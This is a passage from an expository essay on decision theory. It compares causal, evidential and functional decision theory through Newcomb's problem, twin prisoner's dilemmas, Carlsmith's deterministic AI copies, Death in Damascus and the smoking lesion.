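Nozick had asked one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the gum. Yudkowsky's preliminary answer uses CDT's own standards. If people could make resolutions they were unable to break, a CDT agent would resolve to take one box before the predictor examined her, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would have no reason to resolve not to chew gum, since no resolution could change her genes. This shows that the two problems differ in structure, but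 not that an agent who made no resolution should one-box.

Drescher presents similar ideas in *Good and Real* (2006), which tries to reconcile genuine choice with a mechanical, perhaps deterministic, universe. He thinks that an agent can sensibly act as if her choice affected earlier conditions, even though it doesn't cause them. He calls the relation between such a choice and such a condition a subjunctive means-end relation. He also analyses the prisoner's dilemma, which he regards as arguably reducible to Newcomb's problem.

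### Playing against a twin

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin. The two know that they reason in the same way and weigh the same considerations, but they choose in separate rooms. The agent's own winnings are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
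|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to a full box and the agent's own defection to taking both boxes. David Lewis pointed out the equivalence in 1979. A CDT agent defects because defecting earns her another $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000.

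An FDT agent asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should end. If it ends in cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if it ends in defection, both defect and she gets only $1,000, so she cooperates. The twin needn't match her perfectly. If r is the probability that the twin's choice matches hers because they share a decision function, cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000. Cooperation is better whenever r is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the predictor's accuracy.

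Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to groups. Suppose ten agents can each pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows CDT, each votes only if she is already convinced that the other nine will. FDT agents vote because each recognizes that the others are reasoning as she is. This assumes that the ten are alike enough to share one decision function, which is a much stronger assumption about strangers than about twins.

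### A deterministic copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which the two agents are undoubtedly alike. One is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The other is a perfect copy, far away, that receives exactly the same inputs, down to the whiteboard and markers in its room. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. They are too far apart for either to learn the other's choice before making its own.

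CDT recommends taking the thousand. Carlsmith finds this "totally crazy", because without a malfunction both systems must do the same thing, so they will both get a million or both get a thousand. A CDT agent that was 99% sure its copy would take the thousand would value sending the million at $10,000, a sum that neither system can receive.

Carlsmith concludes that an agent can control what it doesn't cause. If the agent wants certain words to appear on its distant copy's whiteboard, it need only write them on its own. It can't make the boards differ, even for a reward of ten million dollars. The copy controls the agent just as much. Carlsmith accepts this and says both are free.

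He then applies the argument to the past. Suppose someone makes the copy on Monday and the two systems choose on Friday. Monday's state and the program already determine what each will do. Yet the agent still chooses freely on Friday, at least if compatibilism (the view that a choice can be free even when earlier events determine it) is true. Whatever it chooses, it will always have been true that Monday's state leads to that choice. If someone locked away a second copy on Monday and ran it after Friday with the same inputs, it would choose the same thing.

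Carlsmith thinks an agent controls some facts about the past in the same way it controls the future. He doesn't mean that the agent changes the past, as someone might replace the milk in a fridge with juice. In a deterministic world, he argues, nobody changes the future in that sense either, but an agent still controls it well enough for practical purposes.

Leslie (1991) made a similar argument about a universe whose two halves mirror each other. If he threw a stone at a bird, his double in the other half would throw one too. Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" the second throw. He grants that this isn't true causation, but thinks it works just as well for guaranteeing that something gets done.

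Critics can say that "control" is the wrong word for a correlation between two systems with the same origin. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the related complaint that nobody can control an abstract function. A deterministic CDT agent can perform only one action, but she still compares several by imagining worlds in which she acts differently. An FDT agent does the same with the outputs of her function. So any principled reason to deny that the FDT agent controls her function's output would also be a reason to deny that the CDT agent controls her act. This seems right about whether either could have done otherwise. But causal theorists care that a CDT agent's deliberation causes her act, while nothing in one room causes what happens in the other.

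Carlsmith's case is a stronger argument against CDT than for FDT. An EDT agent would also send the million, and Carlsmith, who is unsure which theory is right, finds EDT more attractive than many philosophers do. He also notes that the match could easily fail. If a light comes on in one room to show that the other system has already chosen, the two systems no longer have the same input, so the same program can give different outputs.

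A defender of CDT might try to get the same results by supposing that the agent is unsure which copy she is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact simulation of the agent, and she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about what the real person wins, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing the opaque box to contain $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing $1,000. CDT then recommends one-boxing. This doesn't help with Carlsmith's copies, because each wants money only for itself, and whichever copy the agent is, taking the thousand makes it $1,000 richer.

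*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) finds a more general limit on using a theory of which copy one might be to lead CDT agents to the policy that is best when judged beforehand. The paper considers theories that allow an agent to think she might be any exact copy of her that has a chance of existing, and that give no probability to her being in a situation that has no chance of arising. If a slight change in policy can abruptly change how the world responds, there is a problem with only one optimal policy, and no such theory leads CDT agents to choose it.

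### A different output from the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT, which they call FDT′, that tells an agent to choose her type. She looks through the available decision functions, finds the one whose owners do best, and acts as it would. They consider this variant partly because it seems to avoid a difficulty with FDT. An FDT agent has to suppose that her function gives an output it doesn't give, which is logically impossible, whereas an FDT′ agent supposes only that she has a different function, which seems possible.

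On this proposal, the agent's actual function, d, goes through a list of other functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, calculates how much the agent would win if she ran each of them instead of d, and copies the best. But the predictor made his forecast about d. If the agent imagines running f₁ while the forecast of d stays the same, the probability p that the box is full doesn't change. Any function that takes both boxes then seems to win $1,000 more than any that takes one, which is CDT's result.

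To get the million, she must also imagine that everyone who predicted d predicted that it would behave like f₁. But d doesn't behave like f₁, so she is again asking how the world would look if d had a different output, which is the question the variant was supposed to avoid.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore keep the original question, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" In a note to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares add that FDT, like CDT and EDT, prescribes which actions an agent should perform, not which algorithm she should have. If an agent's type is her algorithm, FDT takes her type as given, and she determines the algorithm's output.

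In the behavioural sense of "type", though, she does settle her type, and Levinstein and Soares say so when they discuss a case by Andy Egan. In this case, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. A CDT agent treats being a psychopath as a fact that her act can't alter. As she becomes more confident that she will press, she worries more that she is a psychopath. On the version of CDT that Levinstein and Soares discuss, she ends up very likely, though not certain, to leave the button alone.

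An FDT agent never presses the button. Levinstein and Soares assume that to be a psychopath is to be disposed to do certain things in certain circumstances. What an agent would do depends on her decision function, so if its output were to press, she would be a psychopath. They conclude that setting the function's output changes "what kind of person you are", even if everyone is born either a psychopath or not and no later act can cause that to change.

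The arrow from function to type depends on how Levinstein and Soares define psychopathy. It would no longer belong in the graph if psychopathy were a physical condition of the brain that usually leads to certain behaviour. They mention a similar alternative, in which the condition bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls her actions directly.

Levinstein and Soares model a case of James Joyce's in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they miss. Shooting is worth −30 to someone with the lesion and 10 to someone without it, and not shooting is worth 0. A lesion can't alter what a mathematical function outputs for a given input, so Levinstein and Soares suppose that the lesion affects which algorithm controls the agent, and that with probability y this algorithm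 ignores FDT's advice.

In the remaining cases FDT does determine the agent's action, and the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Multiplying this by the probability that the advice has any effect gives 2 − 2y, so FDT recommends shooting. Here the agent's type is a physical condition that her decision does not affect. Levinstein and Soares stress that this is only one way to fill in Joyce's story, and that others could call for a different choice.

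### The graph of logical dependence

FDT's recommendations therefore depend heavily on which arrows the agent's graph contains. Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote the theory without a graph. They imagined an operator called "true", which would take any logical statement and revise the agent's probabilities to fit a world where that statement was true. One could use it to calculate, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They couldn't define such an operator, so their official formula takes as an input a graph, G, that somebody has to draw.

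CDT also takes a graph as input, but Pearl has worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They aren't sure that a solution would fit within Pearl's framework. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that the theory needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, since few predictors run an exact copy of the agent they are predicting.

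An agent can't tell from a predictor's track record what his predictions depend on. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that a predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows his method would take both boxes, because his prediction depends on her eye colour and not on her decision function. His predictions about blue-eyed people may be as accurate as those of the predictor in the original problem, where the same agent takes one box.

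She can work out this graph because she knows how the predictor makes his forecast. Levinstein and Soares suggest that an agent can also infer some dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Here, once she knows her eye colour, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. But such probabilities don't show what would follow if a function gave an output that it can't give. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss two approaches to that problem, one that uses graphs and one in which the agent searches for proofs.

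## Keeping the act and the type apart: the causal view

Causal decision theorists think a theory of decision should judge an agent's act, because once she has reached the boxes, only what she takes is still up to her, however reliably type and act go together. Her type mattered earlier, when the predictor examined her.

### The dominance argument

Nozick's argument for two-boxing doesn't require probabilities. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. Suppose the agent's friend can see into the closed box from behind. Whatever he sees, he hopes she will take both boxes, and she knows this without seeing the contents herself.

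Dominance reasoning fails when the acts influence the states, as they did for the student who decided not to study. Causal theorists think it is safe here because nothing the agent does now influences the contents of the box. One commenter on *Why one-box?* objects that the same reasoning would also apply in a prisoner's dilemma against a mirror. Whether the reflection cooperates or defects, the player seems to do better by defecting, but if she defects, so will the reflection. The obvious difference is that she causes her reflection's movements but not the forecast, and the commenter asks why causation should matter so much.

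Another commenter in the discussion defends the causal view with an example. White teeth go with a lower risk of lung cancer because smoking stains teeth, but a smoker can't protect his lungs by whitening his teeth. The correlation breaks down when people act on it, whereas a causal connection would survive. This is a good reason to ignore mere correlations in most of life. It is less helpful in Newcomb's problem, where the correlation survives because people who take one box after hearing that the predictor is reliable still nearly always find the million.

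Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument because it holds the forecast fixed while the act changes. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. In their view, every theory has its own kind of dominance. In FDT's version, one output dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse when everything that depends on the output changes too. Switching from one box to two fails this test. They also describe an evidential version, in which one act dominates another if its conditional expected utility is higher. They conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories.

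Someone who doubts CDT doesn't have to accept its way of holding things fixed. But the evidential version of dominance isn't dominance in the usual sense, because it just repeats EDT's ranking of the acts. Nozick's argument compares the acts state by state, so an agent can follow it without knowing how accurate the predictor is.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers point out that they end up with the money. A contributor to the thread imagines a game show with a brain scanner that a hundred people a day have played for ten years. In every broadcast, the one-boxers have won more money than the two-boxers. The contributor asks how anyone could watch this and still take both boxes.

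Gibbard and Harper (1978) answered that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people he expects to act irrationally, irrational people will do well. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, added that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. James Joyce (1999), in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, explaining herself to a rich one-boxer, Irene. Rachel says she knew she wasn't the kind of person the predictor expects to leave $1,000 behind, so she had good reason to think the closed box was empty and $1,000 was the most she could get. She may well wish she were Irene's type, but the wish gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

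Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| Closed box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |
| Average winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The two-boxers do better in both rows, and the one-boxers do better on average because most of them are in the top row. Similarly, a good hospital can lose more patients than a bad one if it takes the sickest. To judge the hospitals, we would compare patients who were equally ill on arrival, and causal theorists think we should likewise compare agents whose boxes had the same contents. This is the right comparison if the agent has no control over which row she is in. FDT's defenders think she does, since the same function that chooses her act determines the forecast.

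### Splitting the winnings

*Why one-box?* presents the two-boxer's answer as an account of who or what earned the money. To find out how much an agent's blue hair contributed to her winnings, one would ask how much the hair caused her to win. It asks the same about her decision and her type.

| | Due to the decision | Due to the type |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

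The bottom row counts the same $1,000 twice, because the two-boxing type causes the decision that collects it. The table also assumes that the predictor is always right. If he is right 99% of the time, the expected amounts in the right-hand column become $990,000 and $11,000, while the left-hand column stays the same. With either level of accuracy, the one-boxing type makes more money, even though two-boxing is the more profitable decision.

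Some commenters thought this made two-boxers pursue "caused gain" instead of money. The poster replied that two-boxers want money as much as anyone does, and that caused gain is only their view of how much money a decision earns. One critic of the split conceded that an onlooker who didn't know the rules of the game would agree with the two-boxers. The onlooker would see the causal agent's decisions earning money, while the evidential agent would seem insane but bizarrely lucky.

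Another commenter suspected that the two sides agreed about who would win what and disagreed only about the word "optimal". But they also disagree about what to do, because two-boxers think that a person facing the boxes should take both. To bring this out, one commenter replaced the million with the life of the agent's daughter. The poster answered that even then the agent's type is what saves the daughter, and the agent can't control what type she was when the predictor looked. This answer is consistent, though uncomfortable to defend.

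The poster compares the two verdicts to a game in which a player picks a colour and then a number from 1 to 4. Red pays nothing, blue pays $5, and the number n pays $n. A player who picks blue can't choose a number and is given 1. The best colour is blue, for a total of $6, and the best number is 4, which a player can pick only after red. (The poster writes that the best number is 1, but this must be a slip.) These claims are consistent, and the two-boxer similarly says that the best program takes one box and the best decision is to take two. She should choose a one-boxing program if she can choose her program before the forecast, but take both boxes if she can choose only how many to take.

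This advice is itself a program, as a commenter pointed out, so the predictor will foresee it and leave the closed box empty. The two-boxer can agree, since that is what she expected. By separating the act from the type, she can explain why she is poor without admitting that she chose badly, and she is still saying which act will leave her with more money. But in separating them, she judges a decision only by what it causes. Someone who thinks a decision can bring in the million without causing it will reject the table's first figure.

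The causal view also makes the rational choice depend on timing. One commenter imagines a predictor who scans the agent's brain at the moment she decides. The poster replies that a two-boxer would take one box if her decision influenced the scan, and both boxes if it didn't. The commenter asks how a fraction of a millisecond could make a choice rational or irrational. The poster answers that time matters only as a sign of whether the decision could have influenced the scan. That seems fair, since a moment's delay can determine whether an act has an effect, as when someone posts a letter just after the last collection.

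### What a decision theory evaluates

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill offers a more general way to separate act from type. An ethical theory can evaluate acts, characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules. Act utilitarianism evaluates only acts. Rule-consequentialism evaluates sets of rules by their consequences, then evaluates acts by whether they conform to the best set, so an act can be right without having the best consequences.

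MacAskill also distinguishes a standard of success from a procedure for meeting it. In chess, the winner is whoever gives checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She would do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. By the same reasoning, learning that utilitarianism is true could make someone a worse utilitarian, for example if other people came to feel used.

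He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares usually ask which decision procedure would get an agent the most utility over her life, and then judge her acts by that procedure. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so on this reading FDT doesn't compete with them. Levinstein and Soares would not accept this reading, since they say FDT prescribes actions. But some of the arguments for FDT do seem to be about procedures. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if a different theory were correct.

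MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. He adds that no human brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a person would be a set of rough rules. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that the procedure should be judged by its expected utility according to the agent's prior. This makes the standard precise but leaves open whether an agent who has learned more should still use that prior.

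MacAskill proposes judging acts, dispositions and procedures by the same standard. According to global expected utility theory, the right act, disposition or procedure is the one with the highest expected utility. In the causal version, global CDT, it is the one with the best effects. He gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator can have better effects because other people may be able to tell what sort of person someone is, and may offer her chances to cooperate only if she has cooperated before.

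The same goes for Newcomb's problem. Like an unbreakable resolution, a disposition to one-box benefits the agent if she acquires it before the predictor examines her, but once she is at the boxes, taking both still gets her $1,000 more. So one-boxing is the best disposition, even though two-boxing is the right act. Acquiring the disposition after the forecast would only lose her $1,000, so global CDT would recommend becoming a one-boxer only for forecasts not yet made.

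An agent can't follow both verdicts, because someone with the best disposition will do the wrong thing when faced with the boxes. MacAskill accepts this. He thinks the act is irrational and the disposition rational, and that no single thing is both. A commenter on *Why one-box?* finds it more troubling that a CDT agent who expected to meet predictors would give up CDT. She would stop caring whether her decisions caused her winnings as soon as she heard about the problem, even though that concern was supposed to justify two-boxing. But a theory can be true even if it implies that people should forget it, as utilitarianism might.

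In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper with an introduction, Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants instead of how she decides. In his version of the twin's dilemma, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A CDT agent who cares only about herself confesses. If she cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, she adds the two together:

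| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| She confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. If Schwarz were building an agent for a world like ours, he would therefore build a CDT agent who cares about others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks people practically never face that choice in real life.

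### The argument restated in 2026

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post of June 2026, uses the distinction between good dispositions and rational acts to challenge FDT. Its author imagines a reliable predictor who threatens to ruin people's lives unless they give him $100, but who threatens only those he thinks will pay. People disposed to refuse are better off, because he rarely threatens them. But someone already facing the threat can avoid ruin for $100, and the author thinks she should pay. Followers of FDT say that refusing is rational because the disposition to refuse is beneficial. The author replies that they need a further argument to show that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is beneficial.

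He or she also denies that FDT earns the most, since each theory comes out ahead if one counts only the kind of gain it recognizes, causal or evidential. In the smoking case, followers of EDT would even be healthier on average than other people, because they smoke less and smoking is correlated with the lesion. This example is weaker than it seems because, as Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed, if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion.

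Some readers defended FDT. One thought the author had won by defining decision theory as the study of acts and treating dispositions as another subject. A defender of CDT questioned the usual claim that a causal agent does badly because others foresee how she will behave. This reader asked why, if she is free to adopt FDT beforehand, she can't bind herself in some other way that already counts as rational under CDT.

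That is a good question about agents who have time to prepare, but it doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when she is standing at the boxes. The two sides disagree about her because they start from different assumptions. The author assumes that an act can be irrational even if being disposed to perform it benefits the agent, and FDT's defenders assume that it can't.

### Whether the problem is fair

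Causal theorists who say that the predictor rewards irrationality are complaining that the game is rigged. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a game can be rigged, and they invented their alphabetical rule to make this point. A predictor could reward only the agents who follow the rule and punish everyone else. Those agents would do best, but nobody would conclude that the rule was a good way to make decisions.

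Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why Newcomb's problem differs from the alphabetical case. First, everyone knows that the alphabetical rule works badly elsewhere, so its success can be dismissed as a fluke, but whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute. Second, the alphabetical predictor pays for an algorithm, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act. An agent has a say in what she does, even if she has none in what procedure she uses. To get the million, she only has to take one box predictably, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They have not found a fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

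Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it includes evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it covers only what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

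Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, even though the punishment depends only on how a player acts, while an agent who follows CDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare Fiona's results with the CDT agent's results in a matching game that uses a copy of him, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

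A commenter on *Why one-box?* suggests another way to test decision theories, by separating two kinds of problem. The first kind can be rewritten to defeat any theory, for example by paying a million to anyone who doesn't use it. The second kind defeats certain theories and can't be turned against the others without becoming like the first. The commenter thinks Newcomb's problem is of the second kind and would prefer a theory that loses only on problems of the first kind. Another contributor proposes a puzzle in which psychological twins are pirates dividing treasure, which might defeat timeless decision theory but not CDT. Nobody in the thread settles whether it does.

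The claim that the predictor rewards irrationality is weaker if he pays for a predicted act rather than for an algorithm. He would then reward even a convinced two-boxer whom he expected to take only one box by accident. But this doesn't show that an agent already facing the boxes can still earn the reward, since the predictor can pay for a predicted act before it happens.

### Whether CDT treats decisions as uncaused

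Some one-boxers in the thread say that two-boxers imagine decisions have no causes, because a CDT agent deletes the arrows into her act. The poster replies that she deletes them only to work out what the act affects, which fits the way people run experiments. A doctor who wants to know what a drug does may give it to patients chosen by coin toss. She does this to separate the drug's effects from the effects of whatever makes people take it, not because she thinks coin tosses normally decide who takes drugs. The CDT agent wants to do the same with her act.

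Another reader turned the complaint against one-boxers, asking whether they think *algorithms* come from nowhere. An FDT agent treats the output of her function as something she can set, ignoring whatever caused her to run that function. She can say that the value of a mathematical function has no causes, but her running that function rather than another does have causes, and she holds those fixed just as the CDT agent holds the forecast fixed.

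Yudkowsky and Soares develop the complaint using a perfect predictor. Their CDT agent, Carl, leaves with $1,000. They ask him what would have happened if he had taken one box, and he says he would have left with nothing. In the situation he describes, a predictor who is never wrong errs just when Carl has to decide. They add that Carl imagines his body doing one thing while his decision function outputs another.

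Schwarz denies the last point. He says that when a causal theorist considers what would happen if the agent took one box, she considers a possible situation in which the agent's function outputs "one-box". He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore detailed theories such as Lewis's and Joyce's and discuss only Pearl's, which he calls sketchy by comparison.

This answers the objection about the agent but not the one about the predictor, who still makes a mistake in the imagined situation. A causal theorist can reply that such mistakes are normal when people ask what would have happened. If someone bets on heads and the coin lands heads, it is natural to say that he would have lost had it landed tails, not that he would have bet differently. The comparison is weaker if he won because he had examined the coin and knew how it would land, which is closer to what Newcomb's predictor does.

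English doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the closed box is made of glass and the agent can see that it is empty. Schwarz thinks she would obviously get nothing if she took only that box. He grants that when the predictor is very reliable, people can also understand "if she took only that box" in a "backtracking" way, as Terry Horgan had pointed out. On this reading, a different act would mean a different past, so she would get a million. But the ordinary reading is still available, and it sounds more natural the less reliable the predictor is.

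### CDT in a deterministic world

The 2026 post claims too hastily that CDT never has to consider a situation in which the initial conditions of the world determine one act and the agent performs another. If the world is deterministic, its state long ago and the laws of nature together settle what the agent does. Had she done something else, either the earlier state or the laws would have had to be different.

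A contributor to *Why one-box?* parodies two-boxing. The predictor shows the agent an empty box and promises to put $1 million in it *after* she takes only that box. She reasons that the Big Bang has already determined whether he will, and that she can't change the Big Bang, so she takes the $1,000 too. CDT doesn't recommend taking both, because taking only the empty box would cause him to fill it, and an act can have effects even if earlier events determined the act.

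But defenders of CDT still need to say what else would have been different if she had acted differently. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), Lewis answered that the laws would have been different. He thought the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have let events take another course. He didn't mean that anyone can break a law of nature. This account suits two-boxers because it leaves yesterday's forecast unchanged.

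The causal view also leads to a problem, as Arif Ahmed showed in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He imagines an agent who must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | She wins $10 | She loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | She wins $1 | She loses $10 |

P is about the past, so the agent can't affect it now, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. CDT therefore seems to recommend Bet 1. But if determinism is true, anyone who takes Bet 1 was always going to take it, so P is false and she loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. The agent can know all this before she chooses. The case doesn't need a predictor.

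In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2021) reply for the causal side that some claims about what would have happened are irrelevant to deliberation. They propose a version of CDT that ignores those claims, so an agent can use it even if she takes determinism seriously. The idea is attractive because it seems pointless for her to worry about winning $10 on a bet that she can't win. But it may be hard to confine the idea to cases like Ahmed's. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works out her act from the state of the world and the laws, winning $1,001,000 is as impossible as winning Ahmed's $10. If she ignores the impossible outcomes, she gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two. With an ordinary predictor who is right 99% of the time, every outcome remains possible and the case for two-boxing is unaffected.

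### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper popularized a story about Death among decision theorists. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, as Death had always expected.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death's appointment book is never wrong about where people will be. The agent values surviving at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000.

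| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Only the top left and bottom right outcomes can happen. An FDT agent compares those two and stays, since she will die anyway and can at least save the $1,000. A CDT agent treats Death's destination as settled independently of her choice. If q is her probability that he is going to Damascus:

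EU(stay) = (1 − q) × $1,000,000

EU(flee) = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, so q is close to 1 and fleeing looks much better. When she notices that she is about to flee, q drops towards 0 and staying looks better. She could keep changing her mind like this until Death arrives. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce have proposed that she should settle into a state of mind in which neither city looks better. The two sums are equal when q is 0.5005, and each city is then worth $499,500 to her. She chooses using a procedure whose result she can't foresee, and stays in Damascus with probability 50.05%. Death can foresee the result, so she dies in either city, and almost half the time she has also spent $1,000 on the journey.

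Yudkowsky and Soares then offer her a truly random coin for $1. If she lets it choose the city, she has a 50% chance of escaping. Allowing for the cost of fleeing on half the tosses, the toss is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. (They print $500,500, but they are right that it equals the value she puts on choosing without the coin.) She already values either city at $499,500, so she expects the coin to leave her $1 worse off and refuses it. Yet she knows that she will certainly die if she refuses and that half of those who buy the coin survive.

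Gibbard and Harper thought that the instability came from the situation, not the theory. Whichever city the man goes to, he will learn that he would have lived if he had gone to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if he had chosen the other city, Death's book would have listed that one. As for the coin, Schwarz says that most causal theorists wouldn't agree that CDT goes wrong in *Dicing with Death*, a similar case of Ahmed's. They can say that Death is already on his way to one of the two cities, just as the million is already in the box or not, and that buying a coin won't make him turn round.

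This is harder to accept than two-boxing. A two-boxer expects to get $1,000 and gets it. The agent in Damascus turns down the coin because she values her chances without it at almost half a million dollars, even though she is certain she has no chance.

CDT may not always recommend refusing the coin. Suppose she must decide whether to buy it before she starts choosing a city. When she considers refusing, she intervenes only on the purchase. Her later choice of a city keeps its usual causes, which Death has studied, so if she expects to refuse, she should also expect him to be waiting wherever she goes. CDT then seems to recommend paying the dollar. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she weighs the coin directly against the two cities, and CDT recommends keeping the dollar.

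## The decision as evidence of one's type: the evidential view

Evidential decision theorists agree with causal decision theorists that the agent's choice of boxes doesn't change her type. They think she should take one box anyway, because doing so is strong evidence that she was already a one-boxer when the predictor examined her, and therefore that the million is there. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) defends this view and states its rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

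Ahmed thinks the rule suits agents who are part of the world they act on. In his view, outside causes affect how a person decides as much as they affect how she digests her food, and no part of her chooses free of their influence. She can therefore learn something about the causes of her choice from the choice itself, just as an onlooker could.

Part of Ahmed's case for one-boxing is that one-boxers win more on average. He also accepts dominance reasoning only when the agent's options provide no evidence about the state of the world, as Weirich (2015) explains in a review of Ahmed's earlier book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, whereas causal theorists require only that the options don't influence that state. Weirich too concludes that dominance can't settle the dispute.

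Causal theorists also say that a one-boxer who finds the million could have had $1,000 more. Ahmed answers with a case in which CDT agents could have done better too. The open box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Before the agent looks inside, she must also bet on whether the forecast was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it was wrong.

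| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes both boxes and bets he was right | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| She takes one box and bets he was wrong | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |

A CDT agent may follow the top row, although the bottom row pays $50 more whatever the forecast was. Weirich replies that the agent directly controls only the choice in front of her, so she should compare single choices, not sequences. This defence of CDT is reasonable, but it makes "she could have done better" a less obvious objection to one-boxing than it first seemed.

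An act can reveal only what the agent doesn't already know. If she has looked inside the closed box, taking it alone gives her no new evidence about its contents, and EDT recommends taking both. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show her the contents unless she pays them $1. An EDT agent pays because she knows she would take both boxes after looking, and the predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. EDT has more trouble with an agent who already knows her type, or who knows what she is about to do.

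### The smoking lesion

The usual counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, then by EDT's calculation:

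EU(refrain) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(smoke) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

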